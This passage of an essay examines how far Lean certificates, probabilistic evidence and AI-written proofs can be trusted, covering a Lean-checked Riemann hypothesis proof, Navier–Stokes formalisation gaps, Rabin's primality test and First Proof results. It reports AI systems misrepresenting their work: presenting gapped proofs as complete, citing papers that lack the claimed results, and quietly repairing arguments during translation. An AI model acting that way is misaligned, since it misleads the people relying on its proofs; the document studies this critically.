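| con-leche's statement comparison | 21:19 | All five main theorems match the challenge |
| lean4lean, file by file | about 21:55 | Accepted all, after Sutherland raised a step limit for five files |

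The theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, because an altered library could have changed the meaning of "Riemann hypothesis" in the final theorem.

At 22:05, Lean's full comparison program and a check of the exported proof by Lean's own kernel were still running. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one type of definition in it. The result in the table comes from a newer version of con-leche.

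The following afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by answering Buzzard's four questions.

The formal statement came from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, or s is 1. Only the exception for 1 will be unfamiliar to mathematicians. The zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires it to have a value, so the statement excludes that point.

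Dozens of people had compiled the code, and all had produced the same export file. Two programs had confirmed that the theorem matched a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other programmers had accepted the exported proof. They read it as plain data, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have affected their results.

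The certificate is so strong because the definition in the theorem's statement comes from Mathlib. Alpöge's code only builds on Mathlib, so nothing in his 17 million lines can change what the theorem means. People who trust Mathlib's definition can know what he proved without reading any of his code.

Claude was involved at every stage. It helped to find the proof, it wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used it to run their checks. Rubinstein describes his separate set of checks, which found no errors, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Claude's opinion of its own work would be worth very little, but the checks do not rely on it. Claude only ran commands whose scripts and output are public, and anyone can run them without it. Two of the checkers that accepted the proof, Bailey's nanoda and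 Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, also predate the proof and are not Claude's work.

Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH) for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... The communities' certificate doesn't mention this result, but Sutherland's checks cover it because it is one of the five main theorems. He notes that "GRH" here refers only to Dirichlet L-functions; the name often covers a much wider family.

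The steps behind the generalised result have therefore passed the same kernels as the rest. Rubinstein explains on his page why the five formal statements mean what they should, but the communities have publicly certified only the formal statement of the original hypothesis.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code

OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations came with a paper and code. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) records that the paper had 166 pages and that formalising and checking the result took another 17 hours. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that it is a mistake to conclude that Lean had checked the paper.

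The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In one example, ChatGPT was given a bad proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When asked to write the proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would have thought the original proof was correct.

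The same thing can happen whenever success means getting Lean to accept some proof of the theorem. An AI system that finds a mistake in the written argument can fix it or prove the theorem another way.

In OpenAI's work, Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the code doesn't follow the paper. One is an estimate of the solution to an equation. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from, while the code uses m + 5. Both arguments break the function into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and add up their contributions. In the paper, these shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the total to be finite. In the code, they shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires the extra derivative.

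The other, larger mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, where the code proves a different inequality from the paper's by a different method. The paper cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the code uses only an easier case of that theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and neither mismatch suggests that it is. The extra derivative makes little difference here because the functions are smooth, so they have as many derivatives as needed. The code also shows that the final theorem holds with the weaker estimate, but it doesn't establish the paper's stronger one. If the stronger estimate were false, the theorem would still hold, but mathematicians who used the estimate in their own work could make mistakes, as readers of Vladimir Voevodsky's false lemma might have.

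Bastounis and colleagues do agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. But they deny that it verifies the written argument, which they think needs the same peer review as any other paper. OpenAI could reply that it promises in its repository to formalise only "the results presented in" the papers, not every argument. This is a reasonable defence of the main theorem's formalisation, but an estimate in a numbered lemma is also a result, so the promise covers it too.

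Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, Alan Turing's classic example of a question that no program can always answer. Before translating a text faithfully, a program would have to know whether the objects in it exist, and no program can always decide that. This rules out a perfect translator for every conceivable text, but it doesn't show how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary papers, which usually define things that exist. Measuring that would require comparing a sample of papers with their code, as Bastounis and colleagues did in two places.

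Even when the code matches the paper exactly, a proof assistant can't settle whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the result seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. OpenAI's fluid breaks down while a smooth outside force acts on it. The official wording of the prize problem allows such a force, but many specialists mainly want to know what happens without one.

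### Whether believing Lean is an appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes theorems that people have checked in Lean. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

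Friedman's model is René Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. Mathematicians can meet this standard better than most people because they can test a claim by thinking. For example, they can test the claim that a straight line never crosses a circle at three points by trying to picture one that does, and failing to picture it convinces them. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between someone who wants to prove a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but Friedman finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own doubts.

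His description fits most people who believe that the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. They haven't run a checker, and they rely on people who have. John Hardwig thought such testimony could give them good reasons to believe the theorem. By Friedman's much stricter standard for knowledge, number theorists don't know most of the theorems they cite.

Lean is also an unusual authority. Its kernel would return the same result on Alpöge's code if a stranger had submitted it, whereas referees read famous authors less closely. Outsiders can test it by trying to make it accept something false, as Kumar's disproof did in July. Mathematicians who run the checker themselves don't have to rely on anyone's word that the proof passed. They depend on it much as they depend on a calculator, and most people wouldn't call that deferring to authority.

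Friedman's argument is more persuasive about what a sceptical person can do that Lean can't. In a seminar, a colleague may ask why a definition excludes the case everyone cares about, or whether the theorem is about anything. Lean's kernel doesn't check for either problem, because it takes the definitions as given. It would have accepted a theorem about the smallest natural number that isn't the sum of two others.

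### What remains to be trusted

Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of these checks doesn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude, but several other things have to be right:

- The formal statement, including every definition behind it. For the Riemann hypothesis, all of these are in Mathlib, where people reviewed them. For a theorem with thousands of lines of new AI-written definitions, this is usually the weakest point.
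- Lean's logic and its three standard axioms. They are consistent if set theory is, together with some axioms about very large infinite sets.
- At least one of the kernels that accepted the proof. A false proof would have to get past all of them, but they are not fully independent. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel in July, because its author had copied that part of the design.
- The program that exports proofs as plain data. If it garbled the Riemann hypothesis in the same way in both the challenge and the solution, the two would still match. Lean's own kernel and lean4lean reduce this risk, because they also checked the compiled files directly.
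- The compilers, operating systems and hardware. People ran checkers written in different languages on different machines, so a fault would have to produce the same wrong answer on all of them.
- The people who reported the results. Dozens of them agree, and a doubter can repeat con-leche's check with about 50 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 64 threads, it takes less than four minutes.

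## Probabilistic evidence and why it is not counted as proof

Believing a theorem because Lean accepted it carries some risk of error, and nobody can reliably estimate that risk. For some other statements, mathematicians can calculate the risk and make it as small as they like, but they still don't call those statements proved. The usual example is the claim that a very large number is prime, supported by a test that makes random choices.

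### The Miller–Rabin primality test

A whole number above 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it, and composite otherwise. Searching for divisors takes far too long when a number has hundreds of digits. Michael Rabin's test of 1980, which builds on work by Gary Miller, looks for a calculation whose result would be impossible if the number were prime. One round for an odd number n goes like this:

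1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd, and call that odd number d.
2. Pick a random whole number a from 1 to n − 1, called the base.
3. Divide aᵈ by n and keep the remainder. If it is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round.
4. Otherwise, keep squaring the remainder and dividing by n, which gives the remainders for a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ and so on. If n − 1 turns up before the power reaches aⁿ⁻¹, n passes. If it doesn't, n is composite.

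For n = 91, n − 1 = 90 = 2 × 45, so d is 45. Squaring a⁴⁵ gives a⁹⁰, which is aⁿ⁻¹, so there is nothing to square in step 4.

With base 3, the calculation is short because 3⁶ = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. Since 3⁴⁵ = (3⁶)⁷ × 3³, it leaves the same remainder as 3³, which is 27. That is neither 1 nor 90, so 91 is composite. This follows because 27² = 729, so 91 divides 27² − 1 = 26 × 28. If 91 were prime, it would have to divide 26 or 28, and it divides neither. The round therefore proves that 91 is composite without finding its divisors, 7 and 13.

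With base 10, the test does not detect that 91 is composite. Since 10³ = 1,000 = 11 × 91 − 1, 10³ is equivalent to −1 modulo 91. Raising 10³ to the 15th power gives 10⁴⁵, which is also equivalent to −1. The remainder is therefore 90, so 91 passes the test.

A prime passes with every base, but a composite number passes with only some. For example, 91 passes with 18 of its 90 possible bases. Rabin proved that an odd composite number passes with at most a quarter of its bases, so the probability that it passes ten rounds with independently chosen random bases is at most 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

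### From the bound to the odds that a number is prime

A composite number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten rounds of the test. The chance that a number which has passed is composite also depends on how common composite numbers are among those tested. If someone runs the test on a list that contains no primes, every number that passes is composite.

Suppose a computer picks a random odd number of 1,024 bits, which is about 300 digits. By the prime number theorem, roughly one number in 710 of that size is prime, and leaving out the even numbers improves this to about one in 355. Before any test, the odds are therefore 354 to 1 that the number is composite. By Bayes' theorem, each round it passes divides those odds by at least 4, so after k rounds

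> odds that the number is composite ≤ 354 / 4ᵏ.

After five rounds, the odds that the number is composite could still be about 1 to 3, even though a composite number has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all five. The odds fall to at most about 3 in 10,000 after ten rounds and about 3 in 10 billion after twenty. They are usually much lower, because most large composite numbers pass with far fewer than a quarter of their bases. A sceptic who starts out a trillion times more doubtful needs only about twenty more rounds to become equally confident.

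These probabilities measure a person's uncertainty, since the number itself is either prime or not. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, points out that standard probability theory has trouble representing this uncertainty because it requires people to be certain of everything that follows from their axioms. Philosophers have proposed weaker rules for people who can't work out every consequence. He also objects to the phrase "probable prime" because it sounds like a kind of number, whereas having passed a test is a fact about a number's history.

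### Don Fallis's challenge

People use numbers that have passed such tests to encrypt messages, but a number gets onto the list of largest known primes only with a deductive proof. In Fallis's *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), the philosopher Don Fallis looks for something mathematicians want to know or avoid that would justify this difference. He considers the likely candidates:

- **Avoiding error.** Dividing n by every number up to its square root counts as a proof that n is prime. For a 20-digit number this can take billions of divisions, and any of them could go wrong. Twenty rounds of Rabin's test need far fewer calculations, so the total risk of error can be lower even after adding the risk of unlucky bases.
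- **Finding errors later.** People can reread a proof, but it took eleven years to find Alfred Kempe's mistake. Anyone who doubts a primality test can run more rounds.
- **Building safely on earlier results.** Small risks add up when theorems depend on other theorems, but this is true of fallible deductive proofs too.
- **Understanding.** Rabin's test doesn't explain why a number is prime, but neither does a long list of divisions.

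Fallis admits that mathematicians' refusal to count probabilistic evidence as proof could be explained if they wanted only methods that can't mislead them when carried out correctly. Rabin's primality test can mislead them even when run flawlessly, because it may pick unlucky bases and pass a composite number as prime. But people make mistakes in proofs, so he asks what mathematicians gain from a guarantee that holds only in principle.

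His comparison is persuasive for single numbers. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was faulty for decades, and nobody would have put the risk of that at 3 in 10 billion. Jody Azzouni's version of the Standard View, which requires only convincing evidence that a formal proof exists, doesn't clearly exclude the test either. Every prime number can be formally proven prime by trial division, so strong evidence that a number is prime is equally strong evidence that such a proof exists.

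### Whether readers can check the evidence for themselves

Easwaran thinks Fallis overlooked that mathematicians, as a community, aim for transferable proofs, whose readers don't need to trust the author. A very long proof can be transferable even if everyone takes parts of it on trust, because readers don't have to accept any particular step on someone's word.

A primality test doesn't transfer in this way. Suppose an author reports that 91 passed with the bases 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 22, 29 and 38. A reader can check all eight calculations and find them correct, even though 91 is 7 × 13. If the author had picked the bases at random, a composite number would have had at most a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing all eight rounds. But the author could have picked them because they work, and a reader couldn't tell from the list.

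Easwaran argues that taking the bases from a public source, such as the digits of π, would not solve the problem, because an author could choose the number to suit the bases. If an argument needs only one prime from a large set, the author could search the set for a composite number that passes with those bases.

A fixed list of bases works when someone has proved that it catches every composite number. For numbers below about 3 × 10²⁴, the thirteen primes up to 41 are enough. Miller showed in 1976 that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, there is such a list for numbers of any size. For a 1,024-bit number, the list contains about a million bases. Levent Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions therefore means that a number is proved prime if it passes the test for every base on the list. That proof of primality would depend on all of his Lean code, while twenty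 random rounds depend only on Rabin's short theorem and on not drawing unlucky bases. Mathematicians also have faster deductive tests that don't need the hypothesis.

The computer scientist Jeffrey Jackson rejects the contrast with ordinary proofs. In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (Jackson, 2009), he compares a primality test to a proof sketch, whose readers fill in the missing steps in their own way. An author can write that a number is prime "as the reader can verify" with Rabin's test, and readers can then choose their own random bases. The bases the author used are only historical detail, like a remark that the author first proved a lemma differently. Jackson thinks that a definition that lets readers fill gaps by deduction but not by random trials assumes what Easwaran set out to show.

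Easwaran had considered this reply, and he answers that readers who run their own test produce new evidence instead of following the author's argument, much as scientists do when they repeat an experiment. That is a real difference, but Jackson is right that these readers don't have to trust the author, and transferability was attractive mainly because it avoided that kind of trust. Easwaran doesn't claim to have shown that mathematicians ought to reject such tests. He expects them to debate whether to accept evidence that doesn't transfer but is easy to reproduce. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis acknowledges that his earlier papers considered only what individual mathematicians want.

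### Whether strong evidence can amount to knowledge

A mathematician might grant that the number n is almost certainly prime and still deny that anyone knows it is. Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* defends this position by analogy with an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. The balls correspond to bases, and a black ball is a base that would show n to be composite. You draw a ball twenty times, putting it back each time, and it is always white. If you now know that all the balls are white, you also know that the next one won't be black. But most philosophers would deny that you know the next one won't be black, just as they deny that people know their lottery tickets have lost before the draw, however long the odds. If they are right, you don't know that all the balls are white either.

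Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, thinks that the best evidence of this kind differs from the evidence that a lottery ticket will lose. A ticket holder has the same evidence whether the ticket wins or loses, whereas a composite number would almost certainly have failed the primality test. Hamami accepts this for the claim that n is prime, but not for claims about particular untested bases. Even if one of those bases would show that n is composite, the person who ran the test would still expect it not to.

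Paseau argues more broadly that no popular philosophical account of knowledge rules out knowing a mathematical statement without a proof. Some accounts allow it, such as the one that requires a true belief produced by a reliable process. Others were never meant to cover mathematics, such as the one that requires the fact to cause the belief. He doesn't consider this conclusive, and notes that the philosopher Marc Lange has proposed a condition on knowledge that would exclude such cases. Even if Paseau is right, someone still has to show that the evidence for a particular statement is good enough.

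He applies the idea to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. Mathematicians have also proved weaker statements, such as Harald Helfgott's 2013 theorem that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Larger even numbers also tend to be sums of two primes in more ways, so an exception should be most likely among small numbers, which computers have already checked. Number theorists are very confident that the conjecture is true, but they don't treat it as a theorem.

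### The Mertens conjecture

The Mertens conjecture shows why mathematicians are careful. It concerns a running total over the whole numbers, starting from 1. A number adds 0 if it is divisible by a square above 1, as 12 is. Otherwise, it adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. The number 1 has no prime factors, so it adds 1. At 10 the total is −1. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that the total at n, ignoring its sign, is below √n for every n above 1. This would have implied the Riemann hypothesis.

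The conjecture has held in every case anyone has computed, up to at least 10¹⁶. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it is false. Their argument didn't produce a counterexample, and nobody has found one since.

The bases in twenty rounds of a primality test are a random sample from a finite collection, and Rabin proved that at least three quarters of that collection would expose a composite number. A composite number therefore passes each round with probability at most 1/4, and this figure can be used in Bayes' theorem. The ten thousand trillion computed cases of the Mertens conjecture are far more numerous, but they are just the smallest ones. No theorem guarantees that a false conjecture of this kind must fail for any particular share of them, so they provide no comparable figure.

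There was also reason to doubt the conjecture despite the calculations. The running total behaves roughly like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses, which repeatedly exceeds √n if the tosses continue forever. For Goldbach's conjecture, similar rough arguments agree with the calculations. This supports Paseau's view that numerical evidence can be good, but most of its strength comes from a reason to expect the untested cases to resemble the tested ones.

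### Theorems with a price

Doron Zeilberger wanted other mathematicians to embrace probable results. In *Theorems for a Price* (Zeilberger, 1993), he imagined the abstract of a paper from around 2100, announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999 and that settling it completely would cost $10 billion. Anyone who combined two such results would have to add their prices.

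Zeilberger based his forecast on a method for proving identities, which are statements that two formulas are always equal. He and Herbert Wilf had reduced many identities to the question of whether a large system of linear equations has a solution. Solving the system with symbols can take a very long time, but solving it with specific numbers in their place is much easier. A random system with more equations than unknowns hardly ever has a solution, so if this one has a solution for several choices of numbers, the identity is very probably true.

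With his price tags, readers would know the risk of relying on each theorem, but the risks would add up. An argument that needed a thousand theorems, each with a 0.00001 chance of being false, could have up to a 1% chance of relying on a false one.

George Andrews, who had used Zeilberger's methods in his own work, replied in Zeilberger and Andrews's *Theorems for a price* that Zeilberger's results provided "not one scintilla of evidence" for the forecast. He asked for computer-discovered identities that mattered elsewhere in mathematics and were too complicated for Zeilberger's own algorithm to prove. Others were making similar predictions. John Horgan's article "The Death of Proof", discussed in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, suggested that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might be a "splendid anachronism".

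Three decades later, De Toffoli observed in *Proofs for a Price* (2024) that mathematicians had mostly used computers to produce rigorous proofs rather than to avoid them. She also questioned whether ordinary proofs provide the certainty that Zeilberger wanted to give up, since people make mistakes when they check them. In a note added to *Opinion 189* (2024), Zeilberger conceded that she was right about the near future but stood by his forecast for the more distant future.

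He expected certainty to become more expensive, but the events of 2026 so far count against that prediction, since an AI system formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. His best remaining argument is that some short statements have only enormously long proofs, so probabilistic evidence may be all that anyone can get for them.

In the early 1990s, computer scientists found a way to use random checks on deductive proofs as well. They showed how to rewrite any formal proof in a longer, encoded form called a probabilistically checkable proof. A checker reads only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. It always accepts a correctly encoded proof, and if the statement has no proof of the permitted length, it rejects any text offered as one at least half the time. Twenty independent checks reduce the risk of accepting such a text to about one in a million.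 A spot check of an ordinary proof would usually miss one false line in a million, but the encoding spreads the effects of any mistake so widely that a few random symbols are likely to reveal it. Somebody must still have a complete formal proof to encode, and mathematicians have little reason to sample that proof when a kernel can read all of it in minutes.

### Agreement among AI answers

If a language model answers twenty times that a conjecture is true, its answers don't give the same assurance as twenty rounds of a primality test, because there is no proved bound on the model's errors and the trials aren't independent.

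Rabin's bound holds for every odd composite number. Nobody has proved that a language model will reject any given false conjecture at least three quarters of the time. Researchers can measure a model's average error rate on a set of questions, but the model may do much worse on the question at hand.

A primality test chooses its bases at random, so its rounds are independent. A language model also makes random choices as it writes, but every answer comes from the same model with the same training. If the model makes the same error each time, twenty matching answers are no better evidence than one. Asking models from different companies may help, but they are trained on much of the same text and can share a mistake.

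A dissenting answer from a language model is also less informative than a failed round of a primality test, which proves that the number is composite through a calculation anyone can check. The dissenting answer settles the question only if it comes with a counterexample or a proof.

Agreement among a model's answers can still be useful evidence. Researchers could ask a model many questions of one kind, several times each, wait for proofs to settle them, and count how often its unanimous answers were wrong. A low error rate would justify some confidence in its unanimous answers to similar questions, as a good record does for a weather forecaster. But a famous open conjecture may be quite unlike the questions already settled, so the error rate may not apply to it.

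Klowden and Tao expect AI systems to become increasingly good at guessing the answers to very complex questions without anything like a proof. They think mathematicians will need standard procedures for citing such guesses responsibly. Number theorists set one precedent before 2026 by stating the Riemann hypothesis as an assumption in every theorem that depended on it. Authors citing an AI guess would also need to report every run, including the ones that disagreed. Someone who asks a hundred times and publishes only twenty matching answers is selecting favorable evidence, as did the author who picked eight convenient bases for 91.

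## Whether an AI system's written proof can be taken on trust

A mathematician who asks a language model about a conjecture usually gets pages of argument in ordinary prose, often without a complete formal check, and she may lack the time or expertise to check them herself. When she can't check a colleague's proof, she would still accept the theorem if the colleague was competent and honest, had checked the proof, and wasn't just repeating someone else's opinion. The question is whether an AI system can meet the same conditions.

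### Competence under test conditions

The best measurements come from First Proof, in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems whose solutions they have not published. The first batch, in February 2026, was informal, and participants ran their own systems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that its staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its ten proofs were likely correct, but one that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the organisers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet.

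The second batch was much stricter. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems whose known proofs were at most eight pages long and had never been public. The organisers first tried the problems on several leading models, and none solved any within 30 minutes. They then ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. About 30 experts refereed the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them.

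A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was so confident that a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to review the fix.

At least one solution passed on seven of the ten problems. But someone who has been handed a single AI-written proof needs to know how often individual solutions passed, and that was 17 times out of 39:

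| System | Solutions that passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil lost one problem to a technical fault, and faults also corrupted part of Momus's run. All the systems except ChatGPT are harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and combine the results.

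The fifth problem, about an equation for heat flow with random noise, had taken its human authors four to five weeks. ProofCouncil solved it by a new route and proved a stronger intermediate result than the authors had. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model inside ProofCouncil, also offered a complete proof, but it used a published theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The difference between "everywhere" and "almost everywhere" was the whole difficulty of the problem, and the organisers thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting the mistake.

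First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch on 14 October. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Three other systems solved four, three and none. The organisers say that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in the previous batch, although their earlier report lists six passes, not seven. They may be counting the problem it lost to the technical fault. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

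A colleague who could solve nine out of ten unpublished problems in a day, in fields ranging from geometry to statistics, would be extraordinary. But the problems had short proofs, so the results are little evidence of how reliable a 200-page argument would be. The systems also did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature. Three of them solved a problem about folded strips by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. An important new theorem is less likely to have such a close precedent.

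### The Erdős problems and OpenAI's 722 papers

Outside controlled tests, it is harder to say what "solved" means. Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Weil deleted the post. The answers may well have been right, but they were evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, not that it could prove theorems.

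The number of attempts matters too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra on 68 conjectures. With one attempt at each and a fixed budget, the model resolved two. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought the total to five. The model proved one conjecture in all four attempts, but two others in only one of three attempts each. Someone who heard only about the successful runs would think the model much more dependable than it was.

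Since then, people have submitted dozens of AI-generated proofs to Bloom's site. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, thinks many of them are likely to be correct. But no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them, and several submitters have said they aren't qualified to judge the proofs they submitted. A chain of testimony has to end with someone who has checked the argument, and for these proofs there may be no such person.

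OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 raised the same problem on a much larger scale. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 papers in 372 families of results, which came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that about half were unverified at the time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%, so "372 solved problems" overstates the company's own claim. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results.

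Counts of the formal proofs also differ. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the problems (about 156), while DeMillo and Lipton reported 162 machine-verified papers. Kevin Buzzard's figure of 45% is higher because it includes papers with any Lean code at all, and for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Most of the release therefore has to be judged as prose.

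OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had been formalised. By 10 October, 14 other papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. On 12 November, Buzzard still counted three retractions.

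OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers, or 0.4%, after somebody found a fatal error in them. The real error rate could be higher, because retractions don't count errors that nobody has found or that OpenAI hasn't acted on, and some papers may not have been read at all. To estimate it, experts would have to referee a random sample of the papers that have no complete formal proof.

### Sincerity

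A sincere colleague believes her own proof and says how much of it she has checked. Nobody knows whether a language model believes anything, but people can measure how often a proof it presents as complete really is complete, which serves the same purpose.

In the second batch of First Proof, some failed answers disclosed that they were incomplete. ProofCouncil's answer to a problem by Larry Guth made clear that it proved only part of the result, and the UCLA system's answer about heat flow acknowledged its gap. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did much worse on Guth's problem. It deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, and it attributed that theorem to an earlier paper by Guth that doesn't contain it.

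Abouzaid and colleagues do not mention the model admitting a gap in any of its five unsuccessful solutions. OpenAI's instructions may be part of the reason. They told the model to "not return until a complete proof is achieved", which left it little room to admit failure.

The third batch changed the incentives. A wrong proof could lose points for correctness, while a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result scored zero. If a system submits nothing when it has no proof, then its submitting an answer is some evidence that the answer is right. But Humanize, a system built on a model whose weights anyone can download, submitted wrong answers despite the penalty. First Proof reports that every one of its answers contained major errors.

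Tao argues that generative AI shows false confidence because it optimises for output that looks satisfactory rather than for the property this appearance is supposed to indicate. Such a system can mislead without any wish to deceive. If the grader used in training rates a made-up citation as highly as a real one, training won't teach the model to avoid making citations up.

### Independence

A second AI system's agreement adds little if both systems make the same mistakes, and First Proof documents two systems doing this. In the problem they were given, coins of different weights have a total weight of 1, and each lands heads with probability p. The task was to find the values of p for which the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p.

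The UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both relied on a lemma that compares unequal coins with equal ones and a second lemma about the equal coins. Both cited published work for the lemmas, but in both cases the cited papers contained neither. Referees found a counterexample to the UCLA system's version of the first lemma. They pointed out that even a slightly weaker statement than ChatGPT's version would imply a form of an open conjecture.

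The UCLA system runs on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so the two solutions were not independent. A reader who saw both might have taken them as independent confirmation, as readers in the 1880s could have done with the two wrong proofs of the four colour theorem.

### Accountability

Journal editors hold authors responsible for correctness, and authors check their work partly because a public mistake would damage their reputation. A language model has no career to protect, and it can't be relied on to explain its proof in five years because its developer will probably have replaced it by then.

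The company behind the model can take some responsibility. OpenAI credited its 722 papers to "OpenAI", with no human authors, and withdrew the faulty ones within a day. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also promises better citations and exposition in future releases. But a company that publishes hundreds of papers at once can keep its reputation after several retractions more easily than a young mathematician with four papers can after one, so the company's name is a weaker guarantee for any single proof.

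*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) proves five new results about Banach spaces, which are mostly infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and other AI agents generated the proofs, and none has been formalised. The two human authors took the more traditional route of checking the arguments and references themselves. They corrected minor mistakes and "take responsibility for the final text and the mathematical correctness". Readers who accept these theorems are relying on two specialists who have read the proofs, so it hardly matters that an AI system wrote the first version. The difficult cases are the proofs on Bloom's site that nobody has agreed to check and take responsibility for.

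### Why the usual signs of care fail

Referees of human papers save time by treating careful presentation as a sign of careful mathematics. Accurate typesetting, full references and well-organised lemmas used to take time, and an author who spent that time had usually thought about the mathematics as well. A language model can produce the same polish almost instantly, whether or not the proof is correct.

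The First Proof referees saw that good writing had become an unreliable sign of a correct proof. They found ChatGPT's solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence) clearly written, but its most crucial step was missing. One referee called ChatGPT's solution to a problem about lattices "not well written", but it was complete and essentially flawless.

The difficult steps are also harder to find in an AI system's proof. Tao describes the "natural friction" in a human proof, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, which shows readers where the author struggled and where to slow down. An AI system can leave out these signs, so that routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

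A referee who takes detail as a sign of difficulty can end up checking the wrong parts of an AI system's proof. A recurring complaint in First Proof was that solutions explained routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. One solution explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1, while others covered the central difficulty with a phrase like "standard arguments".

Citations are a better place to look for errors. In at least seven of the 22 solutions that failed in the second batch, a decisive step or definition rested on a source that did not support it. A reader can check for this by looking up the cited results on which the argument most depends, which is simple but tedious. Referees of human papers seldom do this for an author they trust. First Proof found the models better at citing in the third batch, but judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6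 Astra's ten solutions.

### What a passed review is worth

Experts can't read every proof, so a human or AI reviewer could screen them first. How much to trust a proof that passes depends on both the reviewer's accuracy and the share of submitted proofs that are correct.

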